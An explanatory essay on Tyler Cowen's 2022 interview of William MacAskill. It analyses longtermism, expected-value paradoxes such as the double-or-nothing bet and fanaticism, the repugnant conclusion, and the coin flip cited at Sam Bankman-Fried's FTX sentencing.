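# Tyler Cowen's 2022 interview of William MacAskill on longtermism and the limits of utilitarian reasoning

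## The interview and the views behind it

In July 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed the philosopher William MacAskill on his podcast, Conversations with Tyler. They discussed longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, and the kind of moral reasoning that leads people to it. Cowen teaches at George Mason University and writes for the economics blog Marginal Revolution. MacAskill, then an associate professor at Oxford, helped found effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how their money and careers can do the most good.

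Cowen and MacAskill recorded the episode on July 7. Conversations with Tyler (2022) released it on August 10, six days before MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out. MacAskill was then helping the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried launch the Future Fund, a foundation funding longtermist work. It had moved about $140 million that year, by MacAskill's account in Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022). Cowen ran his own grant program, Emergent Ventures, and had noticed that many of his smartest applicants, especially the younger ones, had taken up effective altruist ideas.

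Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, whoever enjoys it. When the results of an act are uncertain, they usually compare expected values, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. An even chance of saving ten lives has an expected value of five lives, so by this measure it is better than saving one life for certain. Even a small probability can matter a great deal when the stakes are very high, as they are in the cases that interest longtermists. Longtermists use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future value.

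### MacAskill's case for longtermism

*What We Owe the Future* rests on three premises: future people count, there could be a great many of them, and people alive today can affect how their lives go.

MacAskill supports the first with simple cases. Suppose a hiker drops a glass bottle on a trail, and a child will one day cut herself on the pieces. The hiker has the same duty to clean up whether this happens next week or in a hundred years, to a child not yet born. MacAskill accepts two reasons for caring more about the living. People have special ties to their families, friends and fellow citizens, and they owe something to contemporaries whose work benefits them. He therefore asks people to give future generations significant weight, though not always equal weight.

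He has also defended a stronger claim, which philosophers call strong longtermism. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens, and they conclude that in many situations the effect on the long-run future is the most important feature of an act. MacAskill explained why the book stops short of this claim in an August 2022 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a careers organization MacAskill had cofounded. He was very confident of the weaker claim and less so of the stronger one. He also thought the difference did not matter in practice, because society spends perhaps 0.1 percent of its resources on safeguarding future generations and he would be happy if the figure reached 1 percent. That answer is enough for a society's budget, but a single donor choosing between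 malaria nets and pandemic research still has to decide which matters more.

The second premise rests on arithmetic. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. If humanity lasts that long at its present numbers, some eighty trillion people are still to come, ten thousand for every person now alive. (With Wiblin, MacAskill used a more cautious ratio of a thousand to one.) The Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, which would make the ratio a million to one if humanity survived that long, and a civilization that spread to other stars could last far longer. MacAskill gives each possibility some probability and takes the expected value, without predicting that any of them will happen. A 10 percent chance of surviving for five hundred million years is enough to give humanity a life expectancy of fifty million, so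 most of the expected future lies in scenarios that may well never happen.

MacAskill sees two ways to influence the long-term future. People can make it longer, by preventing extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers, or they can make it better, chiefly by improving the values that guide later societies. His evidence that such effects can last varies in quality. The strongest example is carbon dioxide, because physical processes will keep its concentration above the preindustrial level for hundreds of thousands of years. He also cites people who aimed to influence the distant future and succeeded, such as Thucydides, who meant his history to last forever, and the American founders, whose constitution has changed little in almost 250 years. These examples are weaker because they include only successes, and nobody knows how many authors and lawmakers had the same ambition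 and left no trace.

Preventing extinction raises a further difficulty, because if humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, and it is hard to say who has lost anything. MacAskill finds this objection intuitive but rejects it. Almost everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create a person who would live for ten years in nothing but agony. He argues that if the badness of a life is a reason against creating it, the goodness of a wonderful life should be a reason in favor. Many people accept the first claim but hesitate over the second, and he calls this one of the hardest areas of moral philosophy.

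MacAskill also argues that people alive today may have unusual power over the future, because economic growth at anything like the present rate must be a brief episode in a long history. If the world economy grew by 2 percent a year for ten thousand years, output would multiply by about 10<sup>86</sup> (he said 10<sup>87</sup> on the podcast), while fewer than 10<sup>67</sup> atoms lie within ten thousand light-years of Earth. He did not claim to Cowen that this is the most influential time of all, which he thought much harder to show.

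### Cowen's two attachments

Cowen had already set out his own view of the far future in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), a book he worked on for about twenty years. In *The Case for the Longer Term*, an essay summarizing the book, he identifies the two attachments of the title as sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights.

Cowen, like MacAskill, starts by refusing to count people's well-being for less because it comes later. Economists routinely discount future sums of money, and Cowen accepts this for a firm weighing a project, but the practice gives absurd results when applied to the well-being of a whole society. He told Wiblin in Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018) that at rates of 5 or 7 percent a nickel today can outweigh the survival of the world some centuries from now. At 7 percent a year, five cents now counts for as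 much as roughly $25 trillion in five hundred years. Cowen also imagines astronauts who travel at close to the speed of light and return in the distant future having barely aged, and nobody would take less care over their safety because the ship was faster.

Cowen next takes up an old problem in economics. Nearly every policy helps some people and hurts others, and economists disagree about how to weigh the gains against the losses, or whether anyone can. He thinks the problem shrinks when the differences in wealth are large. Denmark today is a better place to live than Denmark in 1930 for virtually everyone. Small differences in growth rates produce gaps of that size if they last long enough. If the United States had grown one percentage point less per year between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans. In a draft of the book, Cowen calculates that a country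 growing at 5 percent a year takes just over 80 years to raise income per person from $500 to $25,000, while a country growing at 1 percent takes 393 years.

Cowen compares a well-run economy to a "Crusonia plant," the economist Frank Knight's imaginary crop that grows by itself and yields more every year. He thinks such an economy comes close to being one because most new ideas stay in use and people build on them. He measures growth by "Wealth Plus," which counts leisure, unpaid work at home and the state of the environment as well as gross domestic product. Growth must also be sustainable, which rules out the kind of forced modernization that the Shah of Iran attempted before the revolution.

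Cowen thinks rights limit what anyone may do for the sake of growth. He does not try to derive these rights, and told Wiblin that they serve as a kind of placeholder in the book. He thinks some acts, such as torturing and killing babies, are wrong however much they might add to future wealth. But he writes in the draft that if aliens were going to destroy the Earth unless someone murdered one baby, people would probably be right to do it. He cannot say where the line falls if the aliens threaten only Nepal, and he admits that this is a weakness.

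In the draft, Cowen also stresses how little anyone can foresee. A driver who stops at a yellow light changes the timing of other people's days, then when their children are conceived, and eventually who is born in later generations. Cowen concludes that only large benefits stand out from this noise, and that the best way to secure them is to build good institutions and follow good rules. He grants that he cannot refute the pessimists who expect progress to reverse. But he told Wiblin that even if they have a 37 percent chance of being right, progress still dominates the expected value calculation. This argument is awkward for someone who would later tell MacAskill that utilitarian reasoning breaks down at very large scales. Cowen evidently trusts that reasoning when it is applied to several centuries of economic growth.

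Cowen may expect humanity to last only several more centuries. When Wiblin asked how many people were still to come, Cowen's likeliest scenario was an average of ten billion people at a time, for centuries but not for 50,000 years. Even 50,000 years would yield fewer than seven trillion people, less than a tenth of MacAskill's figure for an ordinary mammal species. Two people who refuse to discount the future can therefore still disagree enormously about how much of it there is to protect. Preventing extinction achieves less if the future would be short anyway. Cowen does take the danger of extinction seriously. Earlier versions of his book had much more on existential risk, and he cut the material because other writers had covered it, not because he had changed his mind.

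The two men differ more over method than over whether the far future matters. Neither calls himself a utilitarian. Cowen is a pluralist: he thinks that beauty, justice and discovery are good in themselves, alongside happiness, and that no single value always wins. In the draft he half-jokingly describes himself as a "two-thirds utilitarian." Utilitarianism is the view MacAskill is most inclined to argue for in seminars, but he divides his belief among several moral theories and acts on a compromise between them, an approach to what philosophers call moral uncertainty. Cowen objected on the podcast that this was only an indirect form of pluralism. MacAskill agreed that the two look very similar in practice, but he thinks the moral truth itself may be quite simple, even though nobody yet knows what it is. That gives him a reason to keep looking for a better theory when the current one produces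 a paradox, whereas Cowen is readier to conclude that the reasoning has gone beyond the range in which it works.

### The course of the conversation

Cowen opens by asking which inefficient thing MacAskill loves most, and MacAskill picks ScotsCare, a charity for poor Scots in London that dates from the early seventeenth century. They then discuss the suffering of wild animals and what MacAskill calls "the train to crazy town," his phrase for following a moral theory to ever stranger conclusions. Cowen suggests getting off the train early, and tests MacAskill with a double-or-nothing bet on the whole world and with the repugnant conclusion, the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. He asks whether effective altruists should oppose abortion and whether MacAskill would side with humanity in a war against aliens.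 They turn to more practical questions in the middle of the interview: what a lawyer could do for effective altruism, whether gifts to universities and opera houses are a waste, and, after a digression on whether the world is a computer simulation, whether economic growth should come first. They then discuss whether people can recognize a turning point in history while living through it, why effective altruism attracts so many clever young people, and whether it neglects culture. After a quick round of "overrated or underrated," MacAskill closes with his plans, which include a possible new university. Cowen announced the episode on his blog in *My excellent Conversation with Will MacAskill*, quoting at length his own passage calling utilitarianism a "mid-scale theory."

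They never rank the dangers to humanity against one another. MacAskill brings up an engineered pandemic, but as an example of a partly social problem that technology might solve, with early detection systems and germ-killing ultraviolet light. Nuclear war does not come up. MacAskill mentions artificial intelligence twice in passing, once in the discussion of simulations and once when he admits that people in a hundred years may look back on today's worries about AI and bioweapons much as he looks back on John Stuart Mill's fear that Britain would run out of coal. He said more about AI a month later, when Wiblin asked him what longtermists actually work on. He described the effort against pandemics and then named AI as the other big focus "by far."

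## The double-or-nothing bet and other tests of expected value

Cowen asked MacAskill about a bet that he had already posed to Bankman-Fried. A demon offers a 51 percent chance of doubling the world and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears. MacAskill first pointed out that almost all value lies in the future, so doubling only the present world would gain little. Cowen replied that the future would double too.

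One round multiplies expected value by 1.02, since 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 and an empty universe adds nothing. Anyone who maximizes expected value should therefore accept the first round, and every later round for the same reason. After ten rounds, expected value is up 22 percent, while the chance that anything still exists has fallen to 0.51<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.12 percent. Expected value rises because in the one case in 840 where the world survives, it is 1,024 times as large. Since another round always raises expected value, the maximizer never has a reason to stop, and a player who never stops is certain to lose everything.

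The bet is related to the St. Petersburg paradox, an older puzzle about a coin-tossing game. The philosopher Thomas Hurka argued in *Value and population size* (1983) that extra people add more value when the population is small than when it is large. Anyone who agrees has a reason to refuse the bet, because the second Earth is then worth less than the first.

Bankman-Fried saw no such reason. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), recorded six months before MacAskill's episode, he agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian and said he felt "very strongly" that a Benthamite should be neutral about risks to social welfare. He checked that the two Earths could not interact, since humanity might have colonized the second one anyway, and then accepted the bet on Cowen's terms. Cowen objected that repeated play would drive him into nonexistence.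 "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence," he answered. Cowen later told MacAskill that Bankman-Fried had said he wanted to "bite this bullet." Those words are not in the published transcript, but his answer amounts to the same thing. His arithmetic is sound for any fixed number of rounds, but someone who keeps playing will almost certainly lose everything.

### MacAskill's answer

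Cowen said that nobody should take the bet. MacAskill shared the intuition and gave a more extreme example. Given one galaxy full of bliss, he would not risk it for an even chance that all 20 billion accessible galaxies would flourish. He attributed this to "very rapid diminishing returns to value."

MacAskill did not think the intuition against taking the bet settled the matter. He said that expected value theory has well-known problems with tiny probabilities of enormous value, but a 51 percent chance is not tiny, so those problems cannot explain what is wrong with taking the bet. Someone who refuses it would have to hold that the future as it stands is close to the upper bound of value. He guessed that this would be hard to defend, and that every view of the case has some implausible consequence.

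That claim about the upper bound is too strong for Cowen's bet. If an empty universe is worth zero, refusing one round requires only that the doubled world be worth less than 1.96 times the present one (1 ÷ 0.51). A person can believe this at every scale without believing that value has an upper bound. Suppose value grows as the 0.97th power of the size of the world. Each doubling multiplies value by slightly less than 1.96, so this person always refuses the bet, even though value rises without limit. The same person would eagerly accept MacAskill's offer of galaxies, because 20 billion of them would be worth nearly 10 billion times as much as one.

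| Gamble, with nothing left if it fails | A refuser must value the prize, relative to the stake, at less than |
|---|---|
| 51 percent chance of doubling the world | 1.96 times |
| 90 percent chance of doubling the world | 1.11 times |
| 200 rounds at 90 percent, for a world about 10<sup>60</sup> times as large | 1.4 billion times |
| Even chance of 20 billion galaxies instead of one | 2 times |

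MacAskill's own example does depend on the view he found hard to defend. To turn down those 20 billion galaxies, he has to think one galaxy has more than half the value of all of them.

All this assumes that the demon doubles people and planets. If he doubles value itself, the prize is by definition worth twice the stake, so diminishing returns no longer give a reason to refuse. Anyone who still refuses must dislike risk itself. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that this attitude is coherent in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* He writes that most people would think it permissible to take 30 units of something good for certain over an even chance of 100, even if every unit is worth the same to them. One simple risk-averse rule squares the probability of winning before multiplying it by the value of the prize. A 51/49 round is then worth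 0.52 of the present world, so the player refuses, but a 90/10 round is worth 1.62, so the player accepts.

MacAskill also said that he would want better odds, because he gives weight to several moral theories at once. Cowen offered him 90/10 odds, played 200 times. The chance of surviving all 200 rounds is about 7 in 10 billion, while expected value grows about 10<sup>51</sup>-fold. MacAskill had expected this move and granted the point. It seriously weakens his answer, which relied on separating Cowen's bet from the tiny-probability cases, because 200 rounds with good odds add up to a tiny chance of an enormous prize. If expected value misleads people at 7 in 10 billion, MacAskill needs to explain at which round it started to.

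### Pascal's wager, the St. Petersburg paradox and infinite value

Both men knew older versions of this problem. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because heaven is infinitely good, and any chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and a prize that starts at one cent doubles with every head. The player wins one cent half the time, two cents a quarter of the time and four cents an eighth of the time, so each possible length of the game adds half a cent to the expected winnings. Since the game has no maximum length, the expected winnings are infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. Part of the explanation is that extra money matters less to someone who is already rich, but *Resolving The Repugnant Conclusion* (Cowen, 2001) noted that larger prizes bring the paradox back.

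After Cowen mentioned the ethics of the infinite in passing, MacAskill explained the problem. Suppose he thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that a God exists who can create infinite value. One trillionth of infinity is still infinite, so pleasing that God should take priority over everything else, including the finite future that his book is about. MacAskill does not act on this argument, but he offered Cowen no principle for stopping just short of it. Bankman-Fried hesitated here too, telling Cowen that the mathematics works nicely while all the numbers are finite but that he did not know the right framework for infinite ones.

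The 2001 paper gives a reason to doubt that infinity is a good place to draw the line. Cowen first asks readers to compare two gambles. One gives a 1 percent chance of infinite bliss and otherwise an ordinary life. The other gives a 2 percent chance of infinite bliss and otherwise a very painful, though finitely bad, damnation. Both have infinite expected value, but most people prefer the first, so they are evidently not choosing on the basis of the infinity. He then shows that Pascal's argument works without an infinite reward. However good the unbeliever's life and however small the chance that God exists, some finite reward is large enough to make belief the better bet. A finite reward can therefore have the same effect as an infinite one if its size is chosen after the other values are set. Cowen concludes that people who distrust infinities should also distrust unlimited finite quantities.

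This argument counts against how MacAskill handles the paradoxes, because the 200-round bet is as strange as Pascal's wager and involves only finite numbers. It applies less directly to longtermism, because he derives his trillions of future people from evidence rather than picking the number to win an argument.

In his paper, Cowen also criticizes the idea of an upper bound on value. If total well-being can contribute only so much, he writes, then discovering enough people on other planets would make every life on Earth worth almost nothing. So when Cowen urged MacAskill to refuse the bet, he had already published a good objection to the justification MacAskill thought a refusal would need.

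### The dispute over fanaticism

Philosophers call the view that a tiny chance of enormous value can be better than a large good for certain "fanaticism". *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it precisely as the view that, for any probability above zero and any finite value, there is some larger finite value such that having that probability of getting it is better than getting the smaller value for certain. The paper's main example is a donor with $2,000 who can give to a charity that would certainly prevent a death from malaria, or to one that studies whether an exotic form of matter called positronium could run computations in the far future, which might allow infinitely many blissful lives. Under expected value theory, the donor should choose the research even if its chance of success is one in 10<sup>100</sup>.

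Wilkinson also finds this counterintuitive, but he does not trust the intuition. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of catastrophic loss. If people treat even 1 percent as zero, their aversion to long shots is weak evidence against taking them. That is a fair point about positronium, but it does not apply to someone who refuses the 51/49 bet, where neither probability is small.

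His other arguments concern what people must accept if they reject fanaticism. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) develops the same problem into a trilemma. A dying man holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Each trade seems worthwhile, but after 50,000 trades the man has a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years with less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and he dies that night.

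A theory is "reckless," which is nearly what Wilkinson means by fanatical, if it implies that every trade is worth making. If it implies that some trade is not, it is "timid," because a tiny loss of probability then outweighs any gain, however large. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

The devil's trades are a harder test than Cowen's bet. Mildly diminishing returns are enough to justify refusing a 51 percent chance of doubling. But to refuse a 0.999 chance of ten times as much, a person must think the larger prize is worth less than 1.002 times the smaller one, which means believing that the smaller prize is already close to the upper limit of value.

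Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity has odd results in other cases too. One example starts with a rescue that has a 10 percent chance of going ahead and would save 1,000 people. The rescue is then changed so that, if it goes ahead, it has a 99 percent chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1 percent chance of saving 999. That seems a clear improvement. After a thousand such changes, each saving ten times as many people in the good case and one fewer in the bad case, there is a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10<sup>1,003</sup> people, and otherwise nobody is saved. A timid theory can rank this below the original rescue, although each change seemed an improvement. If timidity comes from an upper bound on value, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty could also become trivial because things had gone well in some distant galaxy long ago.

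The obvious remedy is to ignore very small probabilities, but the result then depends on how finely people describe the outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years can also be described as countless slightly different decades, each so improbable that the rule would ignore it. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by having people disregard only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, and find that it still leads to an especially implausible form of timidity.

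Recklessness has bad consequences too. It conflicts with plausible rules for choosing an option that does better in every respect, and it makes any chance of an infinite payoff better than every guaranteed finite one, the conclusion MacAskill refuses to act on. He can't avoid this by dividing his belief among theories, because if he combines them by expected utility, any credence at all in a reckless theory will make him reckless. A proof therefore supports his suspicion that every view has bad consequences, at least for this family of cases, but it doesn't show which view he should choose.

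In the 80,000 Hours interview *Christian Tarsney on future bias and a possible solution to moral fanaticism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney is attracted to a more permissive view, that people must avoid only options that are "stochastically dominated." One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. For a fair coin flip, a ticket that pays $2 on tails dominates one that pays $1 on heads, even though the second ticket pays more if the coin lands heads. In Cowen's bet neither choice dominates, because refusing gives a better chance of keeping at least one world and accepting gives a better chance of having two. Tarsney's rule therefore permits both choices. Under it, MacAskill would not have to accept the bet, but Cowen could not say that Bankman-Fried chose wrongly.

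### Living in a simulation

The same difficulty came up later in the interview, when Cowen asked how moral calculations should change if the world might be a computer simulation. MacAskill said the answer depends on decision theory. Under causal decision theory, people should consider only what their acts cause. He supposed that a future civilization might simulate the present to learn what happened around the arrival of human-level AI. Once it had learned this, it would have little reason to keep running the simulation, which takes a lot of computing power. People inside the simulation would then have a short future and little to gain from trying to improve it.

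Living in a simulation would make much less difference to the case for longtermism under non-causal decision theories, which hold that people should also consider what their choices indicate about the choices of others who reason as they do. If a simulated MacAskill works to protect the future, that is evidence that the real one does too, and the real one has a long future to protect. MacAskill leans toward the causal theory, so he accepts that living in a simulation would weaken the case for long-term work and strengthen the case for helping those who are suffering now.

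Cowen answered that a simulation might run for much longer than the physical universe, at least in subjective time, in which case the long run would matter more. He added that nobody inside could know what the simulators wanted, which might leave people paralyzed. MacAskill replied that they should then act as if the world is real, because that is the only case in which they have any idea what their actions will do. He said this holds even if they are 99 percent sure that the world is simulated.

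The arithmetic supports MacAskill. A 99 percent chance of simulation cuts the expected size of the future a hundredfold, which on his mammal-species estimate still leaves a hundred future people for every person now alive. He was less consistent when he set aside two other possibilities as too speculative: that the simulation runs longer, and that economic growth continues for a hundred trillion years. Expected value theory does not allow ignoring a possibility because it is improbable if the stakes are large enough. MacAskill was in effect discounting small probabilities, which may well be sensible, but he did not say how small a probability has to be before it can be discounted.

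### The coin flip in court

Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, three months after MacAskill's episode came out. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023. Neumeister (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* that customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion.

At Sam Bankman-Fried's sentencing in March 2024, his lawyer Marc Mukasey told the court that he made decisions not with malice but with "math in his head." Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024) records the prosecutor's reply that Bankman-Fried would do it again if he thought the math justified it. Judge Lewis Kaplan then brought up a coin flip described in the trial testimony of Caroline Ellison, who had run Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research. She had said Bankman-Fried would be happy to flip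 a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made the world twice as good (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Kaplan called him "a man willing to flip a coin" over the survival of civilization, as quoted in Blockworks' *SBF's ambitions went too far, judge says when handing down 25-year sentence*. Fortune (2024) reported that Kaplan saw a risk, "not a trivial risk," that Bankman-Fried would do something very bad in future. Cowen recognized the example and reposted his own exchange on his blog, under the title *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*.

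Kaplan used the coin flip as evidence about a person, which is a reasonable use of it. Someone who says he will take any favorable bet gives other people a reason not to leave their money with him. A careful utilitarian would have to count that loss of trust as a harm.

The case is much weaker evidence about the bet itself. Cowen's demon states the odds truthfully and the player deceives nobody, whereas Bankman-Fried guessed his own odds, gambled with his customers' money and falsified records to hide it. Kaplan also doubted that Bankman-Fried's motive was altruism, and thought he had wanted political influence.

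Even a strict maximizer of expected value could have objected to the gambles. Wiblin, who had once called Bankman-Fried's approach to risk "totally rational," corrected himself in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* (2022). A donor who cares about neglected problems will soon run out of excellent projects, so he would lean toward a certain $1 billion over a 10 percent chance of $15 billion. A foundation that loses everything also leaves organizations without funding and careers half-built, which can be worse than never having started. Neither the collapse of FTX nor a lucky recovery could therefore have settled whether expected value reasoning is sound.

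Bankman-Fried's odds of success did not matter legally either. On appeal, he argued that the trial judge should have let him show that his investments were sound and that investors would eventually get their money back. The court rejected this argument in June 2026. It found that he had defrauded FTX's customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money," according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026). He has since asked the Supreme Court to review the case.

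## Whether utilitarian reasoning fails at large scales

Cowen saw the double-or-nothing bet as part of a wider problem. He told MacAskill that utilitarianism is only a "mid-scale theory" that works well enough for questions such as whether rent control or tariffs are a good idea. In his view, it works badly on a smaller scale, because a person deciding how to live can't help favoring some people and things over others. It also stops making sense to him on a very large scale, when the question is what to do about all of nature or about infinite value.

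MacAskill replied with the image of a "train to crazy town." Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had introduced it in Wiblin and Harris's *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021). *When to get off the train to crazy town* quotes her as saying that people who focus on present problems get off before existential risk becomes their only concern, while longtermists stay on, and that "there may be further stops." MacAskill gets off before infinite value, while Cowen suggested getting off "at stop 2, not stop 17."

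MacAskill agreed that the choice is hard. He said he relies heavily on common sense in practice, and can't always tell whether he does so for sophisticated utilitarian reasons or because he is acting as a pluralist. But he thought it was arbitrary to reject utilitarian reasoning only above a certain scale. Nearly everyone agrees that saving ten lives is better than saving one, and that a 50% chance of saving ten is better than saving one for certain. He asked whether this reasoning would break down at a thousand lives, a million or a billion, since nothing seems to change in kind as the numbers grow.

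Cowen needs to explain what goes wrong with utilitarian reasoning as the numbers grow, but he does not need to give the exact number at which it fails, since a boundary can be real without being sharp. MacAskill suggested that the trouble starts when people trade off probability against value. Cowen answered that the repugnant conclusion is just as troubling and involves no probabilities.

### The repugnant conclusion

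The philosopher Derek Parfit set out the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Ten billion people with excellent lives, each worth 100 units of well-being, have a total of one trillion units. A population of more than ten trillion people whose lives are worth 0.1 units each has a higher total. Anyone who ranks populations by total well-being must call the second population better, although its members get little more from life than what Parfit called "muzak and potatoes."

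Many philosophers have looked for a theory that avoids this result without leading to others as bad. Several have proved that no theory can do so while keeping certain principles that seem hard to deny. One of the simplest proofs, by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, assumes that adding people with lives worth living makes things better if no one else is affected. It also assumes that any change that leaves the same people with more total well-being, shared more equally, makes things better.

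| Step | People and well-being per person | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 billion at 100 | 1 trillion |
| Add people with lives barely worth living | 10 billion at 100, and 10 trillion at 0.1 | 2 trillion |
| Raise the total slightly and share it equally | 10.01 trillion at 0.2 | 2.002 trillion |

Each step is an improvement according to one of the two principles, so the third population is better than the first, which is the repugnant conclusion. To avoid this conclusion, a person has to reject one of the principles or, as with the devil's trades, deny that "better than" carries over from step to step.

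The proof supports MacAskill's second reply, that these paradoxes are a problem for more than utilitarians. Neither principle requires believing that total well-being is all that matters, and many people who reject utilitarianism would accept both. MacAskill said that every moral theory needs an account of when creating a happy life is good, and that Cowen was therefore giving up moral consistency as well as utilitarianism. He considers the repugnant conclusion the least bad option. His claim about every moral theory was slightly overstated, because a theory made up only of rights and duties need not rank populations. But such a theory offers little help to a government deciding whether to encourage births.

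The proof also counts against Cowen's claim that size causes the problem, because the argument depends on trading a few excellent lives for a great many poor ones, which doesn't require billions of people. If every population in the table is divided by a billion, the argument starts with ten people and ends with 10,010, and each step is as persuasive as before.

Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, go further than MacAskill. They prove that even theories designed to avoid the repugnant conclusion imply a version of it once other people already exist. One such theory ranks populations by average well-being. Suppose 1,000 people live in misery, each with a well-being of minus 100. Adding ten people at plus 100 raises the average only to about minus 98, while adding 9,000 people at 0.1 raises it to about minus 10. The theory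 therefore ranks adding the 9,000 barely good lives above adding the ten excellent ones. Budolfson and Spears conclude that no plausible theory avoids the repugnant conclusion, so philosophers should stop using it to test theories. Someone could still find Parfit's original case worse, since the extra people in the new one only raise an average that other people's misery has pulled down.

They also find that rival theories often agree about actual policy. People who care about average well-being and people who care about total well-being both have reason to cut carbon emissions as fast as is politically possible. This fits Cowen's view that utilitarianism is reliable at middle scales, because the theories disagree seriously mainly in cases that no government faces.

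### Cowen's theorem and his change of mind

Twenty-six years before the interview, Cowen had proved an impossibility theorem of his own in *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?* (1996). It covers any theory that ranks outcomes by weighing different values against each other, and it shows that no such theory can satisfy four conditions:

1. Universal domain: the theory can rank every possible pair of outcomes.
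2. Total well-being is one of the values that count.
3. No single value, however much of it there is, can outweigh every possible shortfall in all the others.
4. No value fades to nothing at the margin. However much of it there already is, a large enough addition can still outweigh a small gain in something else.

The argument compares a society rich in culture and dignity with a second society that has almost none of either. The second society then gains more and more people with lives barely worth living, so its total well-being keeps growing. The first two conditions require that the theory can still compare the two societies and that the second gets some credit for its extra well-being. If the second society eventually overtakes the first, well-being has swamped everything else and the third condition fails. If it never does, its score keeps rising but stays below a ceiling, so the increases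 must shrink toward zero. For example, if the first society scores 100 and the second starts at 10, the first trillion people might add 45 points, the next trillion 22.5, and so on, halving each time. The twentieth trillion then adds less than 0.0001 points, so a trillion worthwhile lives count for less than a trivial loss of culture, and the fourth condition fails.

Cowen considered the fourth condition the easiest to give up, but he doubted that doing so would help for long. Even if a theory limits the value of extra people, the same problem returns when the population is fixed. In one of his examples, a windfall could make twenty million people fantastically happy or make everyone's chair very slightly more comfortable. If the population is large enough, the more comfortable chairs would produce more total well-being.

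Cowen was harsher about dropping universal domain, which he called "a surrender, not a solution." He argued that the repugnant conclusion seems repugnant only because people think they can compare the two populations and see that the theory has ranked them wrongly. He added that if every theory has ugly implications, one ugly example cannot refute a theory, and philosophers should ask which theory has the least bad ones. MacAskill told him much the same in 2022, but by then Cowen had changed his mind. He said universal domain "doesn't really work anywhere," so there was no reason to expect it of the utilitarian part of ethics.

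His 2001 paper on the repugnant conclusion lies between these positions. Cowen proposed that people fix the largest population they are willing to consider before they start comparing. A theory then ranks every option within that limit but none outside it. One of his examples compares fifty billion people at 800 units each with forty trillion at 0.3. The smaller population ranks higher, with 40 trillion units in total to the larger one's 12 trillion. Parfit could reverse the result by raising the larger population above about 133 trillion, but not if the limit is forty trillion. Whether the repugnant conclusion follows then depends on the numbers.

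To rule out the repugnant conclusion completely, Cowen added that people should judge what one muzak-and-potatoes life is worth partly by imagining billions of them. If the crowd seems nearly worthless, each life in it must be worth very little. This is close to circular, because people would give each life a low value on the grounds that the conclusion is repugnant, then use that low value to avoid the conclusion. Cowen admitted that he had no "knockdown" argument for this approach.

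The 2001 proposal at least partly answers MacAskill's question about where the line falls. Cowen suggested that the finite matter and energy in the universe limit which populations are worth comparing. But a limit set by physics would still allow MacAskill's eighty trillion future people, and far more if humanity reaches other stars. Cowen needs a much tighter limit to get off at stop 2, and he never gave MacAskill one. Dropping universal domain also does not show that longtermists are comparing things that cannot be compared. People may be unable to rank Parfit's two populations and still be sure that a pandemic that killed everyone would be worse than one that did not.

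### Whose side to take against aliens

Cowen also attributed the failure of utilitarian reasoning to partiality, the extra weight people give to their own side. He first asked whether people should worry less about human extinction if intelligent aliens exist who could carry on in humanity's place. MacAskill saw no particular reason to expect a human civilization to be better than an alien one and called it a toss-up. He still thought extinction would be a great loss, because humanity is probably alone in a very large region of space.

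Cowen then offered odds of 1,000 to 1 that MacAskill would fight for the humans in a war. He asked whether there was a 50 percent chance that MacAskill would fight for the aliens if the two sides really were a toss-up. MacAskill said he gives some weight to a view that treats the civilizations as equally promising and some to a view that favors humans, so on balance he favors humans "to some extent." But he thought favoring humans by 10,000 to 1 would be a mistake. He would refuse to improve humanity's chances with a weapon that had an even chance of wiping out both sides.

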